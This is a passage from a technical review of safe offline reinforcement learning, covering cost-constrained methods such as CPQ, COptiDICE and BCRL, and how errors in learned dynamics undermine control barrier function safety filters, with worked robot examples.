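The offline methods sample candidate actions instead, which is simple but unreliable when safe actions are rare. If 5% of a policy's candidates are safe, there is a 44% chance that a sample of 16 contains no safe action. Sampling more candidates raises the chance of finding a safe one, but also the chance of including one whose score is badly overestimated.

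The other drawback is that the learned score may be wrong for actions that the log does not contain. A control-affine model can extrapolate from two recorded speeds to a third because it assumes that its output changes linearly with speed. A general Q network does not assume this, so its output at an unrecorded speed could be anything. Dropping the model thus removes one source of error, but also removes the structure that made this extrapolation possible.

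FISOR, FOCAL and Monotone Viability Learning deal with this by considering only actions close to those in the log. Each is therefore a complete controller, with its own policy cloned or adapted from the behaviour policy, and the experiments do not test it as a filter around an arbitrary outside controller. The filters of He and colleagues and of Sue and colleagues are meant for any controller, but they were learned from dense random sampling or live trials. None of this work demonstrates a filter for any controller that is learned from an ordinary log without a model.

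## Constraining expected cost with a learned cost critic

Barrier methods are designed to prevent every violation. Most methods in offline safe reinforcement learning instead limit the expected total cost of an episode, which is the better goal for some problems.

One reason to constrain expected cost is randomness. A barrier that matches the viable set rejects both the icy ledge from earlier, where the robot falls with probability 0.05 at each step, and a ledge where that probability is 0.001. If a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, the expected discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is 0.84 on the icy ledge and 0.09 on the other. A controller needs this ranking to choose the safer ledge when no option is perfectly safe.

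Many constraints also limit a total. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, wanted simulated robots to use less torque so that their motors would last longer. A moment of high torque harms nobody and only the total matters, so no set of forbidden states can describe this aim.

Limiting expected cost also requires only one cost value per transition, with no margin function or labels for safe states. The constraint is easier to learn because it is a single inequality on an average, whereas a barrier condition must hold at every state in the safe set.

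### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward r, a non-negative cost c and a limit L. The aim is to find a policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ L

The expectation averages over starting states, the policy's actions and the randomness of the system. Xu and colleagues call a limit on this expected cost a soft constraint, in contrast to the hard constraint that FISOR aims for.

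A cost critic Q_c estimates the expected sum for a given policy, starting from a state and an action. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q_c(x, u) = c(x, u) + γ E[Q_c(x′, u′)]

where u′ is the action that the policy takes at x′. The reward critic Q_r satisfies the same equation with r in place of c. The recursion in V-OCBF takes a minimum, so only the worst moment counts, but here the costs add up. The log supplies c and x′, so training needs no dynamics model. The policy chooses u′, however, and the log may never have recorded that action.

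Users usually set the limit on the undiscounted cost of an episode. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, point out that this limit needs converting before it is compared with a discounted critic. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is 10. If the cost is spread evenly, each step has a cost of 0.01, and with γ = 0.99 the discounted total from the start is about 1. A critic value of 10 would correspond to about 100 violations per episode.

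### Lagrangian versions of BCQ and BEAR

The standard way to handle the constraint is to put a price λ on cost, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The policy maximises

Q_r(x, u) − λ (Q_c(x, u) − L)

and training raises λ while the estimated cost is above L and lowers it otherwise. If driving on has a reward value of 8 and a cost value of 3, and swerving has 5 and 1, the policy drives on at λ = 1 and swerves at λ = 2.

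A policy learned from a fixed log must also stay close to the recorded actions. BCQ and BEAR are offline methods that do this but have no safety constraint. BCQ trains a generative model of the behaviour policy and allows only small changes to the actions the model produces. BEAR penalises the statistical distance between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. Xu and colleagues added a Lagrange multiplier for the cost constraint to each, which gave BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian.

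They argue that keeping cost low can conflict with staying close to the log. If half the log comes from an unsafe driver, a policy that matches it will often drive unsafely. Deleting that driver's records removes the conflict, but also removes many of the high-reward transitions. In their tests, BEAR-Lagrangian's multipliers for cost and for distance from the log rose in turn until reward had little influence on the policy. BCQ-Lagrangian did better, though its learning curves fluctuated. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) adjusted the multiplier in their versions of these methods with a PID controller, which responds to the current violation, its trend and its accumulated total.

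The multiplier depends on an accurate cost estimate. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *COptiDICE* why an error in cost matters more than an error in reward. If every reward value is 2 too high, the ranking of actions and the policy don't change, but if every cost value is 2 too low and the limit is 10, a policy with a true cost of 12 appears to meet the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute the erratic results of the Q-learning methods in their benchmark to this sensitivity, since low estimates produced unsafe policies and high estimates produced overly cautious ones.

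### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

Xu and colleagues' method, CPQ, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, so it needs no separate rule to keep the policy close to the logged data.

1. A generative model of the behaviour policy flags those of the policy's actions that look unlike the logged ones. The cost critic's loss then has an extra term that raises Q_c at the flagged actions until they average about 1.5L, well above the limit.
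2. The reward critic learns from the target r + γ E[1(Q_c(x′, u′) ≤ L) Q_r(x′, u′)]. The indicator 1(·) is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it does not, so an action that is too costly or too unfamiliar contributes no future reward.
3. The policy maximises Q_r multiplied by the same indicator.

This resembles Tabbara and Sibai's conservative penalty, but a cost critic takes the action as an input, so CPQ can penalise the action directly, without a learned dynamics model.

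CPQ's first step raises the cost critic's values for unfamiliar actions, but it also raises them for familiar actions near the edge of the data. Xu and colleagues found that a Lagrangian update worked poorly with these distorted values, so CPQ replaces the multiplier on the cost with an indicator that depends only on which side of the limit a value falls. Replacing future reward with zero is pessimistic only when rewards are never negative, which they assume.

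The CPQ experiments used three simulated robots with a torque limit of 30. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe one with high reward. CPQ earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods and stayed within the limit. Its cost sometimes fell well below the limit because the generative model wrongly flagged some familiar actions as unfamiliar. On the later benchmark by Liu and colleagues, CPQ was far too cautious on some tasks and far too risky on others.

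### COptiDICE

Lee and colleagues avoid estimating the cost of a changing policy. They optimise visitation frequencies d(x, u), the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action u in state x. Expected reward and cost per step are then weighted averages, and the problem becomes a linear program:

maximise Σ d(x, u) r(x, u) subject to Σ d(x, u) c(x, u) ≤ L

The frequencies must be non-negative, and the time spent in each state must equal the time contributed by episode starts and transitions into that state. Lee and colleagues also subtract a penalty for departing from the frequencies in the log.

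The algorithm solves for w, the ratio of the new frequency to the logged one. Suppose 80% of the records have no cost and 20% have a cost of 1, for an average of 0.2. Setting w to 1.2 for the first group and 0.2 for the second changes their shares to 96% and 4%, which lowers the average cost to 0.04. The balance condition determines whether any policy can achieve those shares.

A network learns a multiplier for each state's balance condition from logged transitions, and this multiplier acts much like a state value. Given these multipliers and the one on the cost constraint, a formula gives the best weights. In principle, the problem reduces to one convex minimisation, whereas a Lagrangian method trains critics, a policy and a multiplier against each other. The final policy imitates each logged action in proportion to its weight.

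A basic version of COptiDICE still often exceeded the cost limit, because a finite log gives an inexact cost estimate. COptiDICE therefore constrains an upper estimate, which it finds by reweighting the logged transitions to make the cost as high as possible while staying within a set distance of the original data. Lee and colleagues tested this on 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11, COptiDICE generally met the limit, while every other method violated it severely. With very little data, COptiDICE gave up some reward to meet the limit.

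### A budget that changes during the episode

Newer papers question these designs. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that adding penalties, multipliers or distribution matching to an offline method does not reliably balance cost and reward. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) replace the multiplier with ideas from reachability.

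BCRL first ignores reward and estimates the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve, written V_c\*(x) from state x and Q_c\*(x, u) after taking action u in x. It learns both by implicit Q-learning, with the expectile set to favor the lowest-cost logged actions. The controller then keeps a cost budget δ and considers only actions with Q_c\*(x, u) ≤ δ.

In a deterministic system the budget update is simple bookkeeping, δ′ = (δ − c)/γ, where dividing by γ restates the remainder in the next step's terms. Randomness breaks this rule. Suppose a free action leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest possible cost is 0 or to one where it is 4, and ignore the discount. The expected cost is 2, so a budget of 3 permits the action. After bad luck, though, the machine has a budget of 3 in a state that needs 4, and no permitted action remains. Brahmanage and Kumar use a different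 update:

δ′ = V_c\*(x′) + (δ − Q_c\*(x, u))/γ

The budget is now 1 after good luck and 5 after bad luck, which still averages 3. With exact values, some permitted action provably always exists, and the expected cost provably stays within the original limit. An unlucky run receives a larger allowance, which makes sense for a budget but would be strange for a rule against colliding with people.

BCRL trains its policy by pairing each logged transition with random budgets large enough to permit the recorded action. This uses all the data and produces one policy that can be used with any budget. In a small grid world, the method matched the optimal solution when moves were deterministic and earned slightly less reward than the optimal solution when they were random. On recorded ship traffic in the Singapore Strait, BCRL succeeded in 88% of runs, compared with 73% for the best of three earlier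 methods. Its rate of close encounters was 0.26, compared with 0.23 for that method and 0.30 for the recorded ships.

The proof does not cover errors in the learned costs, and an expectile that favours low-cost outcomes does not prevent underestimates. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses an asymmetric loss to discourage underestimates of cost.

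### When a cost critic is a barrier function

Suppose a system is deterministic and its cost c is positive when the machine violates the constraint and zero otherwise. With a budget of zero, BCRL's permitted set is then exactly the viable set. Because costs are never negative, the optimal expected cost V_c\*(x) is zero exactly when some sequence of actions from x avoids violation forever.

The function B = −V_c\* is also a discrete-time barrier function, equal to zero on the viable set and negative elsewhere. If V_c\*(x) = 0, then by the Bellman equation the best action has zero immediate cost and leads to a state where V_c\* is again zero, so B never drops below zero. Likewise, −Q_c\* meets the three conditions that He and colleagues set for a state–action barrier, and a filter that uses it needs no model. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery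 Policy* (2024) uses its cost critic similarly, switching to a recovery policy when the critic predicts an unsafe state.

This equivalence requires the optimal cost. The critics in CPQ and the Lagrangian methods estimate the cost of one policy, so their zero set contains only the states from which that policy stays safe.

Discounting moves the boundary of the value in V-OCBF but not that of the exact cost function, because any state from which a violation is unavoidable has a positive cost, however distant the violation. However, B is constant inside the viable set, so it gives no warning as the system approaches the boundary, and just outside the set its value may be tiny. With γ = 0.99, a single violation 300 steps away with a cost of 1 contributes 0.99^300 = 0.049. The same critic has to represent values of up to 100, for a machine that violates the constraint at every step, and an estimation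 error of 0.05 can hide the distant violation completely. If an engineer accepts values up to 0.1 to allow for such errors, every state 230 or more steps from a single violation is accepted.

At γ = 0.99, applying the cost at every step after a violation, rather than once, makes the signal 100 times stronger. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) use an equivalent design, with a reward of 1 for each safe step and an episode that ends at the first violation. A viable state then has a value of 100, and a state certain to fail in 300 steps has a value 4.9 lower. They prove that subtracting a suitable threshold from the learned value gives a valid barrier function if the error in that value is less than half the smallest gap between a viable state and one certain to fail. The error must therefore be below about 45 when every doomed state fails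 within 10 steps, and below about 2.5 when failure can take 300.

Their experiment, which trained policies online to balance a pole on a cart, also shows that a policy can score well without a valid barrier. One network's policy averaged 493 of a possible 500 steps, but the barrier conditions held at only 48% of the states tested.

### Violations within the limit

A positive cost limit permits violations. Keswani and colleagues use a limit of 10 per episode on some benchmark tasks, where a policy counts as safe if its normalized cost averages 1 or less. If each violation costs 1, a policy that commits nine in every episode has a normalized cost of 0.9 and passes. A policy that commits none in nine episodes and 100 in the tenth also passes. Neither policy would be acceptable if the violations were collisions with people.

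A smaller cost limit gives a tighter bound on how often violations occur. If every violation costs 1, an episode containing any violation costs at least 1, so the share of such episodes cannot exceed the expected undiscounted cost. A limit of 0.01 therefore means that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation, even in a stochastic system where the viable set is empty. But a smaller limit makes learning harder. The critic has to be accurate to within a fraction of 0.01, and Liu and colleagues note that low limits leave few safe trajectories to learn from and many risky ones with high reward. At a limit of zero, the multiplier can never decrease, because the estimated cost cannot fall below zero.

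Engineers can also apply the limit at every state, as CPQ and BCRL do, so that low costs elsewhere cannot offset a dangerous state. This helps only if the limit is small, since a limit of 10 at each state still allows a state that leads to nine collisions. Alternatively, they can assign a cost to coming close to an obstacle as well as to hitting it, so that the critic's estimates reflect danger earlier. That requires a measure of closeness, similar to the margin function in barrier methods.

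A longer horizon gives distant violations more weight. With γ = 0.999, the violation 300 steps away contributes 0.74 instead of 0.049. But the largest possible value also grows from 100 to 1,000, and learning slows down, as it does for V-OCBF. Liu and colleagues found that many methods kept within the cost limit on one simulator's circle-following tasks but not on nearly identical tasks in another. They suggest that the second simulator's longer episodes and shorter time steps were responsible.

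## How errors in the learned dynamics break the barrier condition

A quadratic-program filter needs a dynamics model at deployment, unlike a cost critic or a learned action score. It enforces the barrier condition using the model's estimates of f and g. Where those estimates are wrong, an action can satisfy the condition under the learned model and still take the system out of the safe set.

### From model error to barrier error

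Write f̂ and ĝ for the learned dynamics, and e_f = f − f̂ and e_g = g − ĝ for their errors. The true rate of change of B is then

dB/dt = ∇B · (f̂ + ĝu) + ∇B · (e_f + e_g u)

The true rate of change of B is the modelled rate plus the barrier error. The filter computes only the modelled rate and keeps it at or above −κ(B). Deep inside the safe set, a negative error often does no harm because B is allowed to fall there. At the edge, κ(B) is zero and the filter accepts actions whose modelled rate is exactly zero. With such an action, any negative error makes B fall and carries the machine out of the safe set.

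Suppose an engineer knows that the errors never exceed ε_f and ε_g in size. The barrier error is then at worst −‖∇B‖(ε_f + ε_g‖u‖), and the filter can demand that much more:

∇B · (f̂ + ĝu) + κ(B) ≥ ‖∇B‖(ε_f + ε_g‖u‖)

Every action that meets this constraint also meets the true barrier condition. The right-hand side contains ‖u‖, so the constraint is no longer linear in u. Replacing ‖u‖ with its largest permitted value makes the problem a quadratic program again, but also makes the filter stricter than necessary for small actions.

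Only the component of the model error along ∇B affects the barrier condition. If a model is wrong by 1 m/s about how fast a robot slides along a wall but right about how fast it approaches the wall, the filter still works. An error of 0.1 m/s in the approach speed can break the filter, although its squared error is a hundred times smaller. The usual training loss weights both kinds of error equally.

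*Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) therefore learns how model uncertainty affects dB/dt, because nobody can verify that an action satisfies the condition without estimating that effect. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) split dB/dt into the value predicted by an approximate model and a remainder, and train a network to predict the remainder. When the action appears only in a higher derivative, they repeat the split at each order. Their method kept a simulated two-wheeled robot safe even though the approximate model had the wrong parameters. Both methods assume that an engineer has supplied an approximate model and a barrier function.

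### An unmodelled drift

Take the robot that drives towards a wall at a speed u that the controller sets. The model is still dd/dt = −u, but the floor now slopes, and the real robot also drifts towards the wall at 0.1 m/s. With B = d and κ(B) = d, the filter limits u to d. If the controller keeps asking for 3 m/s, the distance follows

dd/dt = −d − 0.1

Starting from 2 m, the robot hits the wall after 3.0 seconds. Without the drift, it would have been 0.10 m from the wall then. If the wall were only a line on the floor, the robot would cross it and settle 0.1 m beyond, where the filter's command to reverse at 0.1 m/s cancels the drift.

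A steeper κ shortens the overshoot. With κ(B) = 5d, the robot settles 0.02 m beyond the line. In general, if κ(B) = kB and the barrier error is no worse than −m, a system that starts safe never falls below B = −m/k. But the steeper κ also lets the robot keep its speed of 3 m/s until it is 0.6 m from the wall, so it reaches the wall after 1.1 seconds instead of 3.0. It makes contact at 0.1 m/s either way, because at d = 0 the filter allows no forward speed and only the drift remains. With time steps of 0.1 s, k cannot exceed 10, since η = kΔt is at most 1.

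Subtracting the drift bound fixes the problem. The limit becomes u ≤ d − 0.1, the distance follows dd/dt = −d again, and the robot never reaches the wall. If the floor is actually level, the margin makes the robot stop 0.1 m short of the wall. The robot must also be able to reverse, because the limit on u is negative within 0.1 m of the wall. A robot that cannot reverse has no permitted action there, so the quadratic program has no solution.

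If the wheels turn 20% faster than commanded, the distance follows dd/dt = −1.2d. The robot still never reaches the line, because this error in g shrinks along with the permitted speed. An error in g becomes dangerous when the robot has to act to stay safe. Suppose the model now includes the drift, but the motors deliver only 80% of the commanded speed. The limit is u ≤ d − 0.1, the distance follows dd/dt = −0.8d − 0.02, and the robot settles 0.025 m past the line because it reverses too weakly.

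*Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression* (2022) presents a filter that learns a correction to dB/dt during operation. The filter builds this correction from functions of B that vanish at B = 0, so the correction can allow more actions in the interior without loosening the constraint at the edge, where there is no margin. It could not represent the drift in the wall example, which is just as strong at d = 0 as elsewhere, so a filter of this kind has to be safe at the edge before it starts learning.

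### Small errors in the next state

Offline methods usually fit the model to the recorded next state, so the training loss measures an error in position, while the barrier condition depends on a rate of change. Dividing the position error by the time step gives the error in the rate. With a time step of 0.01 s, a position error of 1 mm becomes an error of 0.1 m/s, as large as the drift that drove the robot into the wall. The squared loss would be only one millionth of a square metre, so the model would appear very accurate during training.

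Tayal and colleagues simulate a vehicle that moves at 0.6 units per second with time steps of 0.01 s, so its position changes by 0.006 units per step. A model that predicted no movement would have a squared position error of only 0.000036. A small loss therefore means little unless it is compared with the loss of a model that predicts no change in state.

Switching to the discrete-time condition does not help. If the robot ends each step 1 mm closer to the wall than predicted, and the filter requires B(x′) ≥ 0.99B(x), the robot settles 0.1 m past the line, as before. At that distance, the required 1% correction per step equals the 1 mm error.

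How much the model's error grows over several steps depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Twenty random errors of 1 mm add up to about 4.5 mm, because they mostly cancel, while twenty errors in the same direction add up to 20 mm. A one-step loss is the same in both cases. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) adds a second loss term that penalises the drift accumulated when the model runs for several steps on its own predictions. Castañeda and colleagues also train over several steps, but V-OCBF and Tabbara and Sibai's method fit their models one step at a time.

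### When the log cannot separate f from g

A model can fit every record exactly and still make the filter useless. Suppose the logged controller always drove at half its distance from the wall, u = 0.5d, on a level floor. Every record then satisfies dd/dt = −0.5d, and so do all three of these models:

| f̂ | ĝ | Predicted rate at u = 0.5d | What the filter allows with κ(B) = d |
|---|---|---|---|
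| 0 | −1 | −0.5d | u ≤ d (correct) |
| −0.5d | 0 | −0.5d | Any speed |
| −d | +1 | −0.5d | u ≥ 0 |

The second model attributes all the movement to the drift, so the filter allows every command. The third has the sign of the action's effect reversed. Its filter allows a command to drive at the wall at 3 m/s and replaces a command to back away with a stop. Held-out records from the same log cannot reveal either error, because those records satisfy the same equation.

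In any system whose logged action is a fixed function of the state, u = π(x), the data determine only the sum f + gπ. For any matrix M(x), the pair f + Mπ and g − M predicts every record as well as f and g do, so more data of the same kind cannot separate f from g.

Linear systems have an exact test. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) stacks the recorded actions and states into one matrix and requires its rank to be n + m, the number of state variables plus the number of action variables. In the wall log the action row is half the state row, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. Data from a fixed linear controller always fail the test this way. The amount of data is rarely the obstacle. A linear system with 17 state variables and 6 action variables needs at least 125 steps, provided the actions vary enough. An engineer with the recorded states can check the rank directly.

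Real behaviour policies vary a little, which makes g identifiable in principle, but the estimate can still be very poor. Suppose the logged speed scatters by 0.01 m/s around 0.5d, and sensor noise of 1 mm at intervals of 0.01 s gives each recorded rate an error of about 0.1 m/s. With 100 records near one distance, the standard error of the estimate ĝ is 0.1/(0.01 × √100) = 1, which is as large as g, so ĝ could easily have the wrong sign. With a scatter of 0.5 m/s, the standard error would be 0.02.

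*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions* avoids the problem by collecting training data with random actuator values, held constant for short periods from random starting states, instead of a logged controller. This is sensible for a small drone, but a poor option when the dataset already exists.

A similar weakness appears when the action barely affects B within one step. Kushwaha and Biron found this with a simulated quadrotor that had to stay above a minimum altitude. Thrust changes vertical speed first and altitude only later, so with altitude as the barrier, the action's coefficient in the filter's constraint was about 0.00005. Dividing by such a small coefficient produces very large corrections, and a modest error in ĝ can flip the coefficient's sign. Adding vertical speed to the barrier, as in the safety index, made the coefficient 40 times larger.

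### The slope of the learned barrier

Fitting only the values of B, as V-OCBF does, can also leave its gradient pointing in the wrong direction. The filter then allows unsafe actions even if the learned dynamics are exact.

Suppose the true barrier rises only with distance from the wall, but near the edge the learned one also rises along the wall, so its gradient points 30° from the perpendicular. A robot moves along the wall at 2 m/s in the direction that increases the learned B. This motion adds 2 × sin 30° = 1 to the computed rate of change of B, although it takes the robot no further from the wall. At B = 0 the filter then lets the robot approach the wall at up to 1/cos 30° ≈ 1.15 m/s.

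The gradient of B also scales the model error. A drift error of 0.1 m/s requires a margin of 0.1 where the slope of B is 1, and a margin of 0.5 where a kink in the network makes the slope 5. A fixed margin based on the average slope will be too small at those kinks.

### Testing a learned model in the filter

Tayal and colleagues tested how much the learned model worsens the filter's performance on the simulated vehicle, whose true equations they know. They ran the filter with those equations, with their normal learned model, and with two models they stopped training early. They also trained a barrier on the learned dynamics instead of the logged next states.

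| Training of B | Model in the filter | Model error | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the log | True equations | 0 | 99.52% | 55.91 |
| From the log | Learned | 0.0148 | 98.28% | 54.93 |
| From the log | Learned, half the training steps | 0.0293 | 97.03% | 52.44 |
| From the log | Learned, a quarter of the training steps | 0.0446 | 96.32% | 51.91 |
| On learned dynamics | Learned | Not reported | 94.64% | 46.40 |

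The loss of safety seems more serious than the modest one they describe. Unsafe episodes rise from 0.48% with the true equations to 1.72% with the normal learned model and 3.68% with the least trained one, almost eight times the rate with the true equations. Nearly three quarters of the failures with the normal model disappear when the filter uses the true equations.

The last row supports their decision to train the barrier without the model. They attribute the result to targets that the learned dynamics supply for actions the log does not support. But they generated this log by steering at random over the whole permitted range, so no action was missing from it. A likelier cause is that taking the maximum over actions favors those the model overrates, even where data are plentiful.

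The vehicle is also close to an ideal case for learning a model. It has three state variables, g is constant because the action is the turn rate, and random steering makes f and g easy to tell apart. Stopping training early probably spreads the error over the whole state space, whereas gaps in the log would concentrate it in states the behaviour policy avoided. These are often near the edge, where the filter has to act.

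A second test, presented as a test of robustness to model error, added random noise to the filtered steering command. The share of safe episodes fell only from 98.28% without noise to 97.94% at the highest noise level, 20% of the possible command. The three other barrier methods tested also stayed within half a percentage point of their noise-free results.

This test is much weaker than it appears because the noise has a mean of zero and largely cancels. With a standard deviation of 0.2 rad/s and steps of 0.01 s, the noise changes the heading by about 0.02 rad over a hundred steps, whereas a constant error of 0.2 rad/s in the modelled turn rate would change it by 0.2 rad. Steering noise also cannot push the vehicle sideways, so it does not test the effect of an error in f, such as an unmodelled current or slope.

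Tayal and colleagues' boat task includes a current of up to twice the boat's top speed, which the filter had to learn from the log. The boat avoided both obstacles in 97.56% of episodes. They did not run this task with the true equations, so the result does not show how many of the failures came from model error.

### Margins estimated from data

Adding a margin requires a bound on the error, which the logged data does not include. Castañeda and colleagues use their learned f and g in the filter without any margin and leave uncertainty to future work. Their training loss does include a margin in the barrier condition for logged actions, but this does not protect the machine, because the filter accepts any action that just meets the condition, and an aggressive controller will choose such actions.

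Kushwaha and Biron estimate the bound from held-out transitions. Their model uses the original state variables and 32 functions of them as features, and predicts the next features as a linear function of the current features and the action. This is called a Koopman model, after a theory in which nonlinear motion becomes linear in suitable features. Their barrier functions are also linear in the features, so the discrete barrier condition is linear in the action.

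They fit the model to 10,000 transitions from random actions. On 2,000 further transitions they compare the predicted B(x′) with the real one, and they set the margin ρ to the 95th percentile of the absolute difference. The filter then requires

predicted B(x′) ≥ (1 − η) B(x) + ρ

If the prediction error never exceeds ρ and the quadratic program never needs its slack variable, the true B(x′) is at least (1 − η)B(x), and the safe set is forward invariant. Because ρ is a 95th percentile, the first condition fails by design. If deployment resembled the calibration data, the error would exceed ρ on about 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode, although B is usually large enough that a single such error does no harm.

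They tested the filter while a controller learned online, so these are not offline results, but the relation between ρ and safety is instructive:

| Task | Margin ρ | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, both tasks | 0.0009 | 0% |
| Quadrotor, both tasks | 0.0013 | 0.4% |
| Walker | 0.698 | 37.0% |
| Half Cheetah | 1.782 | 82.8% |

The last two robots have a speed limit as their constraint, which Safety Gymnasium officially sets at 3.21 for Half Cheetah. A margin of 1.78 takes up more than half of that. Kushwaha and Biron blame the feet hitting the ground, which changes the speed abruptly in a way their linear model cannot reproduce. Adding more features did not help much. On Walker, a Lagrangian method without a filter broke the limit in only 3.3% of steps.

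Part of their explanation of the failure is wrong. They write that when B is far below zero, the right-hand side of the constraint becomes negative and every action satisfies it. But with η = 0.9, a Half Cheetah at B = −18.8, the lowest value they report, would need a predicted B of at least −0.10 on the next step. No action can achieve that, so although the margin correctly reflects a bad model, the filter has to rely on the slack variable. The high slack rates they report on both robots fit this reading.

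An engineer can compute ρ from a log before the machine moves. A large value is a clear warning, but a small one is less reassuring because ρ measures the error only at logged actions. The filter replaces the controller's action only when something is wrong, and it tends to choose actions whose safety the model overestimates.

### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one with a chosen probability. It sets the margin ρ to the k-th smallest of the N errors in the calibration set, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If the next error comes from the same distribution as the others, and the order of the errors carries no information, it is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 errors, so it exceeds ρ with probability at most α. With N = 2,000 and α = 0.05, ρ is the 1,901st smallest error.

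This guarantee covers one step and one barrier function. The simplest way to cover a whole episode is to add up the failure probabilities of all the steps and barrier functions. Kushwaha and Biron consider 1,000 steps, two barrier functions and a total failure probability of 2%, which allows a failure probability of 0.00001 for each barrier function at each step. With 2,000 calibration errors, the margin would have to be the 2,001st smallest. No such error exists, so the margin becomes infinite and no action can satisfy the condition. They estimate that a useful bound needs at least about 100,000 calibration transitions.

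Some offline logs are that large (the Hopper log that Tayal and colleagues used has 1.32 million transitions), but consecutive transitions resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent ones. With such a small α, ρ also lies close to the largest error in the calibration set, so one badly predicted impact in the log can set the margin for every state.

The more serious difficulty is the assumption that the next error comes from the same distribution as the calibration errors. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that their controller, as it learns, visits states that differ from those in the calibration data. They recommend monitoring the real errors against ρ and point to versions of the method that reweight the data or update the margin during operation. In the offline setting, the distribution changes once, at deployment, when the new controller and its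 filter replace the behaviour policy, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

Other approaches get stronger guarantees by assuming more. *Learning Robust Safety Controllers for Uncertain Input-Affine Polynomial Systems* (2024) computes a robust barrier and its controller from a finite record of states and actions, without fitting a model. The method requires polynomial dynamics, bounded disturbances, and data that pass a rank test like the one for linear systems. Of these, only the rank condition can be checked from the logged data.

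*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) enforces safety on a known reference model, while an adaptive controller makes the real system follow it. For example, if a real robot stays within 0.05 m of a simulated one, keeping the simulated robot 0.05 m from a wall is enough to keep the real one from hitting it. The filter's margin covers the gap between the barrier values of the model and the real system, and how fast that gap changes. Adaptation needs live measurements, so an engineer who has only logged data can prepare the scheme but cannot tune it.

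### Requiring safety under every model in an ensemble

A margin can also vary from state to state, growing where the model is uncertain. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a calibrated model, which predicts a set of next states that is certain to contain the true one. Whenever B(x) ≥ 0, every next state in the set predicted under the controller's action must also have B ≥ 0. This is the discrete barrier condition with η = 1, applied to the worst state in the set.

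In the wall example, three models might estimate the drift at 0, 0.05 and 0.15 m/s. A barrier that is safe under all three is safe for the true drift of 0.1 m/s. Where the log is dense, the three estimates agree, so requiring safety under all of them is barely more restrictive than requiring it under one.

Luo and Ma build the other barrier properties into the network's formula:

B(x) = 1 − softplus(h(x) − h(x₀)) − U(x)

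Here h is the network, x₀ is the starting state, and U is a hand-designed function that exceeds 1 at unsafe states and is close to zero elsewhere. Softplus is smooth and always positive, so B is negative at every unsafe state. At the starting state softplus equals 0.69, so B is about 0.31. Training therefore only has to enforce the condition on next states. The program keeps a collection of states with B ≥ 0 that violate this condition most, and updates the network to correct these violations.

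The CRABS algorithm starts from a safe controller that earns little reward. It then repeatedly collects data inside the certified region, refits the models, enlarges the region and improves the controller. On four pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state variables, it had no violations in any of four runs. The baselines had at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the simple pendulum, and several hundred on some tasks.

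The theory assumes a calibrated model, which the practical model only approximates. Luo and Ma train several networks on the same data and use each network's mean prediction as a possible next state. The true next state will almost never equal one of these few predictions, so safety depends on it lying among them and on B varying smoothly between them. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same error. In the log where u = 0.5d, every network could learn the model with ĝ = 0, and they would then show no disagreement. Luo and Ma call their set a coarse approximation and state that they do not provide an end-to-end guarantee.

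With a fixed log, the certified region also can't grow beyond what the first set of models allows. In CRABS, new data reduce model disagreement just outside the region, so the next barrier can include more states. Luo and Ma name model accuracy as the main obstacle to larger systems, and report that accurate, calibrated predictions are hard to get in high dimensions, even on the training distribution.

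### Whether learning without a model avoids the error

A one-step action score replaces the dynamics error with an equal error in the score. If the network's output for the wall robot at 2 m is 0.01 above the correct score, 0.2 − 0.1u, the speed limit rises from 2 m/s to 2.1 m/s. A dynamics model that omits a drift of 0.1 m/s would raise the limit by the same amount, and in both cases the robot ends up 0.1 m past the line.

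The exchange still has advantages. The score is the single number that decides whether an action passes, so training spends no effort on motion along the wall. The score also needs no gradient of B. But the exchange does not solve the identifiability problem. In the log where u = 0.5d, every record has a score of 0.05d, so a network that outputs 0.05d for every action fits the log perfectly and lets any speed pass. No method can learn from that log what a different speed would have done.

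Scores and barriers learned through a recursion have a further source of error because their targets contain the network's own output. The gap between a learned value and its target is called Bellman error. If this gap is at most ε at every state, the contraction property guarantees only that the learned value is within ε/(1 − γ) of the exact solution. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.01 permits an error of 1. Errors seldom reach this worst case, but the errors of a dynamics model used only in the filter are not multiplied this way.

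V-OCBF has errors from both the learned dynamics model and the Bellman recursion, and the vehicle experiment shows roughly how large each is. With the true equations in the filter, 0.48% of episodes were unsafe, including any caused by Bellman error, the discount or the slope of B. Using the learned model instead added 1.24 percentage points. The model therefore caused more unsafe episodes than the recursion on this small task, but the reverse could be true for a robot with a larger state and actions with longer-lasting consequences.

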